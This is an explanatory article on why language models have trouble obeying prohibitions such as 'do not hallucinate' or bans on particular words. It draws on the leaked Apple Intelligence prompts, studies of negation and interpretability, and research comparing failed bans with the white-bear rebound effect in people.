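# Negative instructions to language models, such as "do not hallucinate", and why they are hard to obey reliably

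## What a negative instruction asks of a language model

A negative instruction, or prohibition, specifies what a language model's output or action must not contain, such as a particular word, a subject or an invented fact. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,500 prompts (the texts that instruct a model) from public code on GitHub and found a negative instruction in roughly 31% of them. The targets included wordiness, hallucination and bias. Prohibitions made up about 7% of all the instructions, though the count is approximate because a language model labelled them and sometimes mistook a restriction for a negative instruction.

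The instruction "Do not hallucinate" drew public attention in August 2024, after a Reddit user, devanxd2000, found what looked like the prompts behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in the system files of a test version of macOS 15.1. In *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reprinted one of them, for a feature that rewrites a draft email reply. It specifies a concise, natural reply of at most 50 words and ends with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." Hallucinating, in this field, means presenting a plausible false statement as fact. Pixel Envy's blog post *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* considered it fair to assume that these files produce the results users see, but cautioned that they might not.

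Many readers found the line comic. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence prompts found in the Mac beta* called it "optimistic" because such systems have no reliable way to determine whether their output is true. A popular reader comment under MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* made the same objection. Most defences were modest. One reaction collected by the blogger Michael Tsai in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* granted that the line would not stop hallucination but said it was worth including if it improved results on average. A commenter under Slashdot's *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered In macOS Beta* also thought "slightly better answers" was the more useful test. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, writing as yoavg (2024), went further in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* and argued that the instruction is not absurd.

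The two camps were partly answering different questions, but the sceptics' objection also applies to the modest defence. If nothing inside a model separates its true statements from its false ones, the line could still reduce errors by making replies shorter or vaguer, but it could not steer the model away from false statements in particular. Apple did not rely on the line alone. In a companion prompt that MacRumors reprinted, the model only extracts the questions from an incoming email and suggests possible answers. The person replying picks the answers, which leaves less for the model to make up.

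### How an instruction reaches the output

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability may fall on "Paris". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

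P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An instruction is part of the prompt. It can affect the output only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and it cannot block a word outright. A model obeys "do not use the word Paris" if the instruction lowers the probability of "Paris" enough, at every position, that the software choosing each word never picks it.

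The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's billions of parameters so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. In instruction tuning, which comes next, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which response is better. Most of a model's readiness to treat "do not" as a command comes from this later training. Rana (2026) points out in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that research on instruction tuning has concentrated on telling models what to do and has paid much less attention to prohibitions.

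Developers can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of anything the user types. The Apple prompts are examples. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, Apple staff explain that the company trains its model to obey such instructions over users' prompts. This training establishes which text should take priority in a conflict, but it does not give the model an ability it lacks.

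*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that models produce instead of admitting uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty would be a form of abstention, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The survey also recognises partial abstention, as when a reply declines to answer and then guesses anyway. It is unclear whether such a reply breaks "do not hallucinate", because the guess may be false but the reply hardly presents it as fact.

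### Kinds of prohibition

Similarly worded prohibitions differ a good deal in what a model needs to obey them. Two of the examples below come from the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company added a line against mentioning goblins and similar creatures because a quirk of training had led its models to use them often in metaphors. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the same prompt also bans destructive commands.

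| Kind | Example | What the model needs | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ban | "Do not use the word Paris" | The forbidden word and its variants | The text |
| Topic ban | No religious or political stories (Apple Photos) | A grasp of what a passage is about, in any wording | The text and a judgement about it |
| Ban on a stylistic habit | No goblins unless they are relevant (Codex) | A way to override a pattern that training made likely | Many outputs, to see whether the habit persists |
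| Action ban | No destructive commands (Codex) | A forecast of what a command will do | A log of commands and their effects |
| Ban on falsehood | "Do not hallucinate" (Apple Mail) | A signal of which statements are false | The facts |
| Conditional abstention instruction | "Answer only if you are at least 75% sure" | An estimate of its own chance of being right | The answer and the model's confidence |

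Some instructions don't fit neatly into one row. Apple's photo prompt also rules out stories that are sad in any way, and a story about a grandfather's last summer may be sad without containing any word that a list of banned words would catch. The goblin line makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request, so the model has to judge relevance as well as suppress a habit.

Action bans can conflict with instruction tuning. Apple's prompt for summarising messages, which TechRadar's *Apple Intelligence's secret instructions just got revealed* quoted, includes "Do not answer any question from the messages", but developers train these models to answer questions. A slip also does more harm in a coding agent. The Codex prompt's example of a destructive command is `git reset --hard`, which discards a programmer's uncommitted changes to tracked files.

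Conditional instructions differ in what the model has to check. Apple tells its mail assistant to output an empty list if the email contains no question, which the model can check by reading the email. "If you don't know the answer, say so" has the same grammar, but the condition is about the model's own knowledge, which it can't determine from the text of the prompt.

### The steps of obedience

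In Rana's example, a prompt requests the capital of France but bans the word Paris. The model first has to register the "not" and work out what it applies to. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a robotics paper, formalises this by placing a negated instruction in a triple (ℓⁿ, A, ℓᵉ). ℓⁿ is the instruction itself, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate"; A is the set of affirmative instructions that comply with it, such as placing the hamburger or the fries; and ℓᵉ is the excluded behaviour, placing the chips. A robot that misses the word "except" may treat placing the chips as one of its targets.

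Recognizing the negation helps little unless the model also represents what the ban covers. For the France question, ℓᵉ is simply any reply containing "Paris". Other word bans cover more words than they list. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. Their prompt also banned every word derived from the same root as a forbidden one, so the models had to work out most of the forbidden words themselves. "Do not hallucinate" excludes every reply that contains a false statement, but it doesn't list any of those statements.

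To obey a negative instruction, a model has to notice that its next output would break the rule before writing it. It writes one token at a time and cannot retract a token that is already part of its answer. When a forbidden word spans two tokens, the first could also be the start of a permitted word. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them a draft to check. But a false date is hard to catch even in a draft, because a wrong year has four digits and sits in the same place in the sentence as the right one. The model can only detect the error from what it has stored about the event.

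Finally, the model needs something else to produce. Rana suggests "the city on the Seine", or an acknowledgement that the question has no answer without the banned word. An empty reply would obey any prohibition, so a ban is useful only alongside a task, and the two can conflict. Candussio and colleagues chose Taboo because a player must suppress the most obvious words and still give a clue that lets someone guess the target. The alternative to hallucinating is a correct statement or, if the model has none, an abstention. Apple's two sentences mention neither, and the same prompt asks the model to make the draft "nicer and complete", which may lead it to add a detail that nobody provided.

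A model can fail to obey at any of these points, so a violation does not show where it failed. Rana therefore separates comprehension from compliance. A model can process a negation correctly and still produce the forbidden word.

### Checking whether the model complied

A program can check a word ban by matching text. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a widely used test, IFEval, from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, including bans on given keywords and on commas. Somebody still has to choose the matching rule. Rana ignores case and counts the forbidden word only when no letter or digit touches it, so "Paris." is a violation and "Parisian" is not. That rule would miss violations in the Taboo study, which also bans words from the same root. Formatting can cause errors too. Zhou and colleagues describe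 a case in which a model ends an email with exactly the required phrase but puts it in bold, and the asterisks that mark the bold type prevent a match. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" is much harder to check because, as Zhou and colleagues remark, the standard itself is unclear.

A program cannot check whether a model has obeyed "do not hallucinate" by matching text. Suppose the mail feature produces "Thanks, I'll bring the signed contract on Thursday." A program could check for a banned word such as "Thursday" from the output alone, but to check whether the sentence is true, it would also need to know whether the sender is coming on Thursday and has signed the contract. Apple also instructed the model to output only valid JSON (a standard format for structured data). Commentators in heise's *AI*, a news report on the Apple files, doubted that a model could follow even this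 instruction reliably, and thought it more important that the software check the format afterwards and try again until the result is valid. A format check would not catch an invented appointment, because false information can be correctly formatted.

People often use "do not hallucinate" interchangeably with conditional abstention instructions such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure", but whether a model follows the second kind depends on its own confidence. A model that is 40% sure and answers anyway breaks the 75% instruction even if it happens to be right, while a model that is 90% sure follows it even if its answer is wrong. Under "do not hallucinate", the right answer would comply and the wrong one would not.

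Apple's later advice to developers makes a similar distinction between unwanted output and untrue output. In the 2025 talk, Apple staff recommend an all-capitals "DO NOT" for output that a developer has observed and wants to stop. For facts, they recommend either not relying on the model, which is small at around 3 billion parameters, or writing verified information into the prompt. The company's written guidance, *Prompting an on-device foundation model*, suggests making a plain request such as "Answer this question" and then evaluating the results "instead of trying to enforce accuracy".

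### Positive instructions for comparison

A positive instruction specifies what to produce. "Answer in three sentences" describes the reply the user wants, whereas "do not make the answer verbose" describes a failure and leaves the desired length open. The second example comes from *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026), which recommends stating targets affirmatively and keeping prohibitions for hard limits. The tutorial offers this as a design principle and does not test it.

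Positive and negative instructions can also differ in how long they apply. A model told to mention a keyword three times has complied after the third mention, while a ban on the keyword applies until the final token. If, for illustration, each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the ban, the chance of a clean answer would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real risks are not independent, and they are not equal either, since most positions in a text offer no occasion to write the forbidden word, but small risks do accumulate over a long output. Some positive instructions, such as "write in French", also apply throughout, but they at least describe what the model should write at each position.

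Some prohibitions can be rewritten as positive instructions without loss. "Use no capital letters" means the same as "write in lowercase" because the ban leaves only one alternative. Banning one word leaves nearly the whole language open, so the prompt writer has to choose a target that the ban did not imply. "Do not hallucinate" can be rewritten as "say only what is true", but this is no easier to obey, because the model still has to distinguish true statements from false ones. Loweimi and colleagues suggest instead telling the model to use only the provided sources and to say so if the evidence is missing. This gives the model a target and an acceptable way to decline. It also changes the test from whether a statement is true to whether it is supported by the supplied text, which the model can check in the prompt.

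## Why a ban on a word can fail

Researchers test whether a model understands negation by giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation and checking whether its answers or probabilities change. To test whether it obeys a ban, they tell it not to use a word and count how often the word appears. Until recently, most of the research used paired prompts, so it provided little evidence about compliance.

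### How earlier models read "not"

Language models in 2019 often ignored negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text, and several similar models. They negated nearly 43,000 fill-in-the-blank statements and compared the models' answers to the original and negated versions. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", with a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

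Kassner and Schütze suspected that models read negation poorly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in training text. Their follow-up suggests that the training task matters too. They trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in blanks in sentences about invented facts, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The model memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of the unseen ones right. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly.

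The same paper contains an early sign of priming, a rise in a word's probability caused by mentioning it. When Kassner and Schütze put a stray word in front of a statement, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Stray words that were already plausible answers cut BERT's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on most sets of questions it had previously answered correctly, while random words usually lowered it much less. A ban on "Paris" in a question about France also puts a plausible answer into the prompt, so it could have the same effect. But BERT wasn't trained to follow instructions, and it wasn't told to avoid the stray word.

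In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) reversed the prompts of nine datasets, so that a request for the correct answer to a question became a request for the incorrect one. As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it did better on the original prompts and worse on the reversed ones. Its average over the two stayed near 50%, which is what a model would score if it treated them as the same instruction. Even the best method they tried scored about 31 points below three 13-year-olds who did a sample of the tasks. The reversed prompts use words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural" but never "not", so the result concerns opposite instructions in general.

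It seems odd that a larger model should do worse, and other researchers soon found more examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 11 tasks, found through a public contest, on which performance fell as models grew. One of them was NeQA, a set of negated questions with two answer choices, such as "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage". Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained the pattern by splitting the task into two skills: answering the original question and telling a negated question from an original one. A simple formula captures the argument. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly with probability q and takes the negation into account with probability r. Its expected accuracy on the negated question is then

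rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

If the model always ignores the negation (r = 0), its accuracy is 1 − q, so a model that can answer 90% of the original questions correctly scores 10% on the negated ones, and getting better at the original questions lowers that score. If it always takes the negation into account (r = 1), it scores 90%. Zhang and colleagues found that question answering improved steadily with model size, whereas the ability to distinguish original from negated questions stayed low and then rose sharply. Performance on NeQA could therefore fall and then recover as models grew.

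*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 contest tasks and found that performance recovered on six of them. With better prompts, the recovery came at smaller model sizes. Adding one worked example to the prompt turned every declining trend flat or U-shaped. These results contradicted the early impression that scaling up models could only make them worse at handling negation.

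### Negation in current models

Models have improved a great deal since then, but negation still causes errors. In 2025, Barreto and Jana tried to reduce these errors by adding warnings to prompts or assigning the model a persona (*This is not a Disimprovement*). Overall accuracy rose by at most about 3 points over most of the methods they compared, although it rose by up to 25 points on questions in which the negation appears in a distractor.

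*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test. It used about 105,000 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted only cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. The eight models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of these cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at about 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. These rates probably exaggerate the trouble that negation causes in ordinary use, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that treated the "not" as a typing mistake would count as failing.

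Models told to avoid their original answer repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to use the same replacement for each type of answer, such as "Paris" for capitals, and they failed more often when that replacement was the answer to avoid.

Models show a similar weakness on moral questions. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in 14 dilemmas "should" or "should not" take some action. A consistent model would judge the action the same way under both wordings. Four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". Human coders confirmed that the agree-or-disagree format inflated the apparent endorsement, but the instability was real. Larger commercial models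 were mostly steadier. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the version that does not. Elkins and Chun stress that they tested judgements about proposals, not obedience to prohibitions.

A negation can shift a model's probabilities towards the right answer and still leave the wrong answer ranked first. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a positive prompt and a negated one, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and each prompt had one right and one wrong completion. The models ranked the right completion higher on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with more than 91% of the positive ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right completion, though often not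 by enough to change which completion ranked first.

Zhou and colleagues examined the models' internal parts to find out why they failed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the middle layers, the researchers found heads that represent the negated phrase as a single idea, so that "not gas" raises the probability of "solid". Heads in later layers worked against this by promoting words that often occur near the negated one. When the researchers stopped the later heads from bringing in earlier information, accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, for example from 45% to 66% in Mistral-7B. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the later heads explain only some of the failures.

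Yoon and colleagues give a somewhat different account. In their main model, Gemma 3 12B, negation mostly works by weakening the retrieval of the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative. One attention head cut its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Amplifying the neurons that promote alternatives fixed about 41% of the failures. They then trained the model to make larger corrections when it was more confident in the original answer. This raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other kinds.

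The two studies disagree about how much suppression contributes, but both found that the negation was active inside the model even when the answer was wrong. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) adds evidence from translation. In six open models, the researchers isolated a pattern of internal activity that represents negation in one language and used it to add or remove negation in others, including English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. This shows that the models have clearly learned something about negation. However, none of these studies measures how often a model avoids a word when told to.

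### Semantic pressure

Rana ran that test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. The dataset has 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer. The prompts include idioms ("Spill the ___", which calls for "beans"), facts, common knowledge, creative prompts and surreal sentences that the model is unlikely to have seen. In the baseline condition, the model answers in one word. In the ban condition, the prompt also bans the expected word by name.

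Rana's main measure is semantic pressure, the probability that the model would produce the word if nothing forbade it. A word can appear in several forms, such as "Paris", "PARIS" or "Paris.", and each form may take more than one token. The definition therefore multiplies the token probabilities within each form and adds up the forms:

P₀ = Σ P(s₁ | prompt) × P(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × …, summed over every form s of the word

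P₀ is the probability that the model says a word when the prompt doesn't ban it, and P₁ is the probability when the prompt does. Suppression is the difference, P₀ − P₁. If the model would say "Paris" with probability 0.9 and the ban lowers this to 0.3, suppression is 0.6. If the ban instead raises it to 0.95, suppression is −0.05 and the ban has backfired.

Rana then generated 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word. The paper exists in two versions, and the corrected one revises the numbers and withdraws part of the explanation. Its fitted formula for the probability of a violation is

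p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Working through three values of P₀ gives:

| Semantic pressure (P₀) | −2.95 + 2.76 P₀ | Fitted violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 39% |

The measured violation rate rises from about 5% among the prompts with the lowest pressure to about 44% among those with the highest. The formula gives 5% at P₀ = 0 and 45% at P₀ = 1, so it fits the data well at both ends. The fit is less certain in the middle. In the first version, only 391 of the 2,500 prompts had a pressure between 0.2 and 0.8, and the violation rate was about 20% throughout that range. A smooth curve may therefore overstate how steadily the rate rises.

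The ban can be judged by comparing the violation rate with the semantic pressure. A word with a pressure of 0.9 would appear in roughly 90% of answers without a ban, so a violation rate of 39% means that the ban prevented more than half of its appearances. The ban still failed in about two answers out of five, which would be unacceptable for a rule that has to hold every time.

The relationship is useful for prediction because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can estimate P₀ before writing a ban. Rana compared different prompts and did not vary the pressure on the same prompt, so the results don't establish the first version's claim that higher pressure causes more violations. High-pressure prompts may differ in other ways, such as how many acceptable alternatives they leave.

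### What happens in the last layers

Rana tracked the forbidden word's probability through the model with the logit lens, which turns the model's internal state after each layer into provisional probabilities for the next token. The word has almost no probability through most of the network, whether or not the model goes on to obey. In the first version's analysis, the probabilities for successes and failures diverge in layers 21 to 27, the last seven.

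Rana then split each late layer's effect between attention and the feed-forward network. Attention tends to lower the forbidden word's probability, and the feed-forward networks tend to raise it. In the paper's first version, the final layer's feed-forward network added 39 percentage points to that probability in failures and 10 in successes, while attention subtracted 13 and 5. Attention lowered the probability more in failures than in successes, but the feed-forward network's increase was larger still.

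Part of that contrast would exist without any ban. Failures come mostly from prompts with high semantic pressure, where the model's final layers have to raise the expected word's probability a lot to make it the likely answer. Comparing successes and failures at the same pressure would better show whether the feed-forward networks respond to a ban differently in the two cases.

This account also differs from Zhou and colleagues' account, in which late attention heads promote the wrong answer. The studies used different models and tasks, and completing "an animal that is not an amphibian" differs from obeying a command. In both accounts, though, the wrong word can become the most likely output late in the network, after an earlier signal has counted against it.

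Rana tested the role of individual layers with activation patching, which means copying a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. Rana copied the state from the run without a ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. In the first version's results, copying the state at layers 24 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 3 to 7 percentage points. At most earlier layers, it lowered the probability, in some cases by more than 20 points.

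These results show that the late layers affect the outcome, but not that they cause the violations. Copying the model's entire final state from the run without a ban would reproduce that run's answer, whatever had gone wrong earlier, so we should expect some rise near the end wherever the ban was having any effect. The experiment also replaced everything at a layer at once, and Rana acknowledges that patching single attention heads or neurons could locate the responsible parts more precisely.

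### Does naming a word make the model say it?

A popular explanation for failed bans has less support than it first seemed to. The explanation is that naming a word, as in "do not say Paris", makes a model more likely to produce it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The first version of Rana's paper classed 87.5% of the failures as priming failures and concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk. The corrected version withdraws the attention-based explanation behind that figure.

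The original classification counted a failure as priming if the ban had raised the word's probability or if the model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". But successful answers had nearly the same attention pattern. On high-pressure prompts, the first version reported average attention scores of 0.205 for the forbidden word and 0.141 for "do not" in failures, compared with 0.200 and 0.142 in successes. The forbidden word received more attention on average in both groups, and a pattern that is about as common when a ban works as when it fails cannot explain the failures.

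In the corrected version, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The figure for successes is the baseline for interpreting the figure for failures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts end in a violation, close to the proportion in the first version's internal analysis. The ban would have raised the word's probability in 54 of the 200 failures and 104 of the 800 successes, so the model would still have obeyed on about two-thirds of the prompts where the probability rose. The risk of a violation would be about 34% when the probability rose and 17% when it did not. A rise is therefore associated with more failures, but it is far from a full explanation of them.

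In another 40% of failures, the ban noticeably lowered the word's probability, but the model still produced it. This fits what Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. found for negated questions, where the correction was present but too weak. About a third of Rana's failures belong to neither group.

By these figures, naming a word in a ban does not usually backfire for this model. The ban raised the word's probability in a minority of failures and a smaller share of successes. It could still backfire for words the model was very unlikely to use. The fitted formula gives a violation rate of 5% even when P₀ is zero, and the predicted rate stays above P₀ until P₀ reaches about 0.06. But a curve of this shape can never reach zero, so the 5% may partly reflect the choice of formula.

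A second experiment, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), separates the effect of mentioning a word from the effect of forbidding it. When a prompt directly mentioned a concept, its name appeared in 48% of outputs, against 10% when the prompt did not bring it up. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, the name never appeared, whether or not the prompt named it, so naming it did no measurable harm to compliance. Even so, the meaning of the text shifted measurably towards the forbidden concept, though much less than after a direct mention. It is a separate question whether this shift amounts to ironic rebound, the effect in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more accessible.

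Rana suggested banning a whole category, such as cities, or describing the forbidden word by a rhyme so that the prompt never contains it. The first version offered these as likely improvements but did not test them. The data therefore show how often bans that name a word fail, but not how much of the failure comes from naming it.

### How far the result extends

All of Rana's figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model, answering without reasoning first. Larger or differently trained models may have a different curve. Size is not the only factor, though. In the game of Taboo, Candussio and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 avoided all the forbidden words in 98.5% of its clues when it was told the words in advance, and in 34% when it was not.

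The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A player of Taboo can describe the target in many ways, whereas Rana's model had to answer in one word. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" is banned, no correct one-word answer is left. "The city on the Seine" would obey the ban but break the one-word limit. Some of the violations may therefore have occurred because the instructions conflicted and the model prioritized answering correctly.

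Testing only one-word answers also doesn't show how small risks add up over a long text. Semantic pressure changes from one position to the next, and Rana measured it at only one position, so the formula cannot predict how often a ban will fail over a whole document.

Finally, Rana sorted the internal measurements by whether the forbidden word appeared in the answer. The failures therefore include both cases where the ban had little effect inside the model and cases where the model suppressed the word strongly but not enough, and an average over the two may describe neither. When the answer is a random sample, a prompt with a 45% chance of a violation can also land in either group by luck, so two prompts with almost identical internal activity may count as opposite results.

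## Whether a forbidden idea stays active inside the model

When a model obeys an instruction such as "do not mention white bears", the idea may still be active inside the model and affect the rest of what it writes. Several research groups have likened this to ironic rebound in people, but most of the results from models don't meet the fairly strict definition of the human effect.

### The white bear experiment

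In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked people to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they thought of one anyway. The participants could not suppress the thought, and typically mentioned the bear about once a minute, according to Harvard University's web page *Thought Suppression*. When the researchers then asked them to spend five minutes thinking about the bear, they thought of it significantly more than people who had been given that task from the start.

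Psychologists call this later increase "rebound" and an increase during the attempt to suppress the thought "immediate enhancement". Both are measured against people who deliberately concentrate on the thought. Someone who thinks of the bear once a minute while trying not to has failed at the task, but this is an ironic effect only if people who are trying to think of the bear do so less often.

In 1994, Wegner proposed ironic process theory to explain these results. *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear*, a study of unwanted sounds, summarises the theory's two processes: an operating process searches for other things to think about, and a monitoring process keeps checking whether the unwanted thought has returned. The monitor has to hold some representation of the white bear to recognise it. Searching takes effort, so when a person stops or is too busy to do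 it well, the monitor keeps checking for the unwanted thought and tends to find it.

The theory predicts that people with a second mental task will think of the bear more often even while trying not to, an effect called immediate enhancement. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) tested this in a meta-analysis, *Ironic effects of thought suppression*. Earlier meta-analyses had consistently found rebound, in which the thought comes more often after suppression ends, but little immediate enhancement. Wang and colleagues found rebound with or without a second task, and immediate enhancement only with one.

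The human evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. A 2025 review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, says that the rebound has not been replicated enough and that publication bias is likely. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people who practised suppressing particular fears showed no rebound three months later. The effect of a second task is also open to dispute. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that such a task makes people switch back and forth, which could disrupt suppression by itself.

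Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. *Taming the white bear* lists several alternatives to Wegner's explanations, including that people prime the unwanted thought by repeatedly encountering it. Priming would be the easiest of these to reproduce in a language model, since it requires neither effort nor a process that monitors for the thought.

### Separating mention from prohibition

A prompt that says "do not mention X" contains X. Comparing it with a prompt that never brings X up therefore measures two effects at once. If A is the strength of the idea inside the model, then

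A(forbidden) − A(absent) = [A(mentioned) − A(absent)] + [A(forbidden) − A(mentioned)]

The effect of mentioning X is A(mentioned) − A(absent), and the effect of forbidding it is A(forbidden) − A(mentioned). If the effect of forbidding is positive, the ban has made the idea more active than a mention alone would, which resembles an ironic effect. If it is zero or negative but A(forbidden) is still greater than A(absent), the idea persists despite the ban, but the ban hasn't backfired.

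### Distance from the ban

In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues looked for rebound in nine open models, from the small GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They built about 5,000 prompts from a template with a topic, a ban and some distracting text. In one prompt, they requested a text about farm animals, banned any mention of sheep, and then added a remark about cows and pigs as sources of food. The distracting text ranged from 0 to 1,024 tokens and stood in for the second task in human experiments. Some of it was related to the topic, some was grammatical filler, and some repeated the surrounding content. They did not have the models write full answers, but measured the probability that the next token after each prompt would be the forbidden word.

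Their main measure is

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − μ

where ℓ is the length of the distractor, ranked from 0 to 1 for each model, and μ is the average of log₂ p(X) over the longest 5% of distractors. The unit is the bit, so a value of 1 means that the forbidden word is twice as probable as it is after the longest distractors. Mann and colleagues interpret positive values as ironic rebound.

In eight of the nine models, related distractors gave clearly positive values. Averaged over all lengths, with negative values counted as zero, the excess ran from 1.7 to 4.3 bits, or a factor of roughly 3 to 19. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 0.09 bits. Size does not explain this, because GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had one of the strongest effects, at 4.1 bits. Mann and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may differ because of its architecture or a larger share of synthetic training data, but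 they did not test either explanation. They also report that repetitive distractors produced the least rebound. This is true of most of the models, but in Bloom-560M and Qwen3-14B repetition produced about as much as related text did.

This measure's baseline cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word. Every prompt contains both, so Δs compares a recent ban with a distant one. Mann and colleagues treat the word's probability after a long distractor as its natural probability, reasoning that the instruction has lost most of its effect by then, but the effect of the mention has faded too. A model that was unaffected by "do not" and favoured words it had seen recently would also show positive values that shrink with distance. In all eight models with a clear effect, the excess had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range, which is consistent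 with fading priming.

The experiment also had a matched neutral condition without the instruction. Removing the instruction removes the forbidden word too, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of prohibiting the word from the effect of mentioning it. Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and OPT-2.7B, have had no instruction tuning. They treat "do not mention sheep" as text to continue, so a higher probability of "sheep" in these models is weak evidence of how a model trained to obey would handle the same ban.

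Mann and colleagues then disabled the more than 1,000 attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it, and the rest made little difference. At least 80% of the rebound came from 15 to 20 heads. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. In Rana's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the decisive changes came in the last few layers. The amplifying heads might respond to the ban, or they might copy any word that appeared recently. Disabling them on prompts that mention the word without forbidding it would help show which.

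### Reading the idea from the model's activity

A more direct method is to look for the forbidden idea in the model's internal activity. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* does this with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from the numbers a model computes at a given layer. A probe gives a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means the concept is recoverable from the model's activity. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes for 17 categories of concept, including weapons, politics and the white bear, and applied them mainly to Llama-3.1-8B.

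Each test started from a prompt such as "Describe an arctic environment." The researchers left it as it was, added "Include white bear in the description", or added "Do not mention white bear". At the tokens associated with the concept, the average scores were as follows:

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
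| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

At layer 12, the probe scores a forbidden concept 0.690 higher than an absent one. Mentioning the concept raises the score by 0.763, and forbidding it instead of requesting it lowers the score by 0.073. At layer 0, the model's input before any processing, forbidden and requested concepts score the same. The probe can only be detecting the word itself at that stage, which suggests that much of what it recovers at these tokens is the presence of the concept's name in the prompt.

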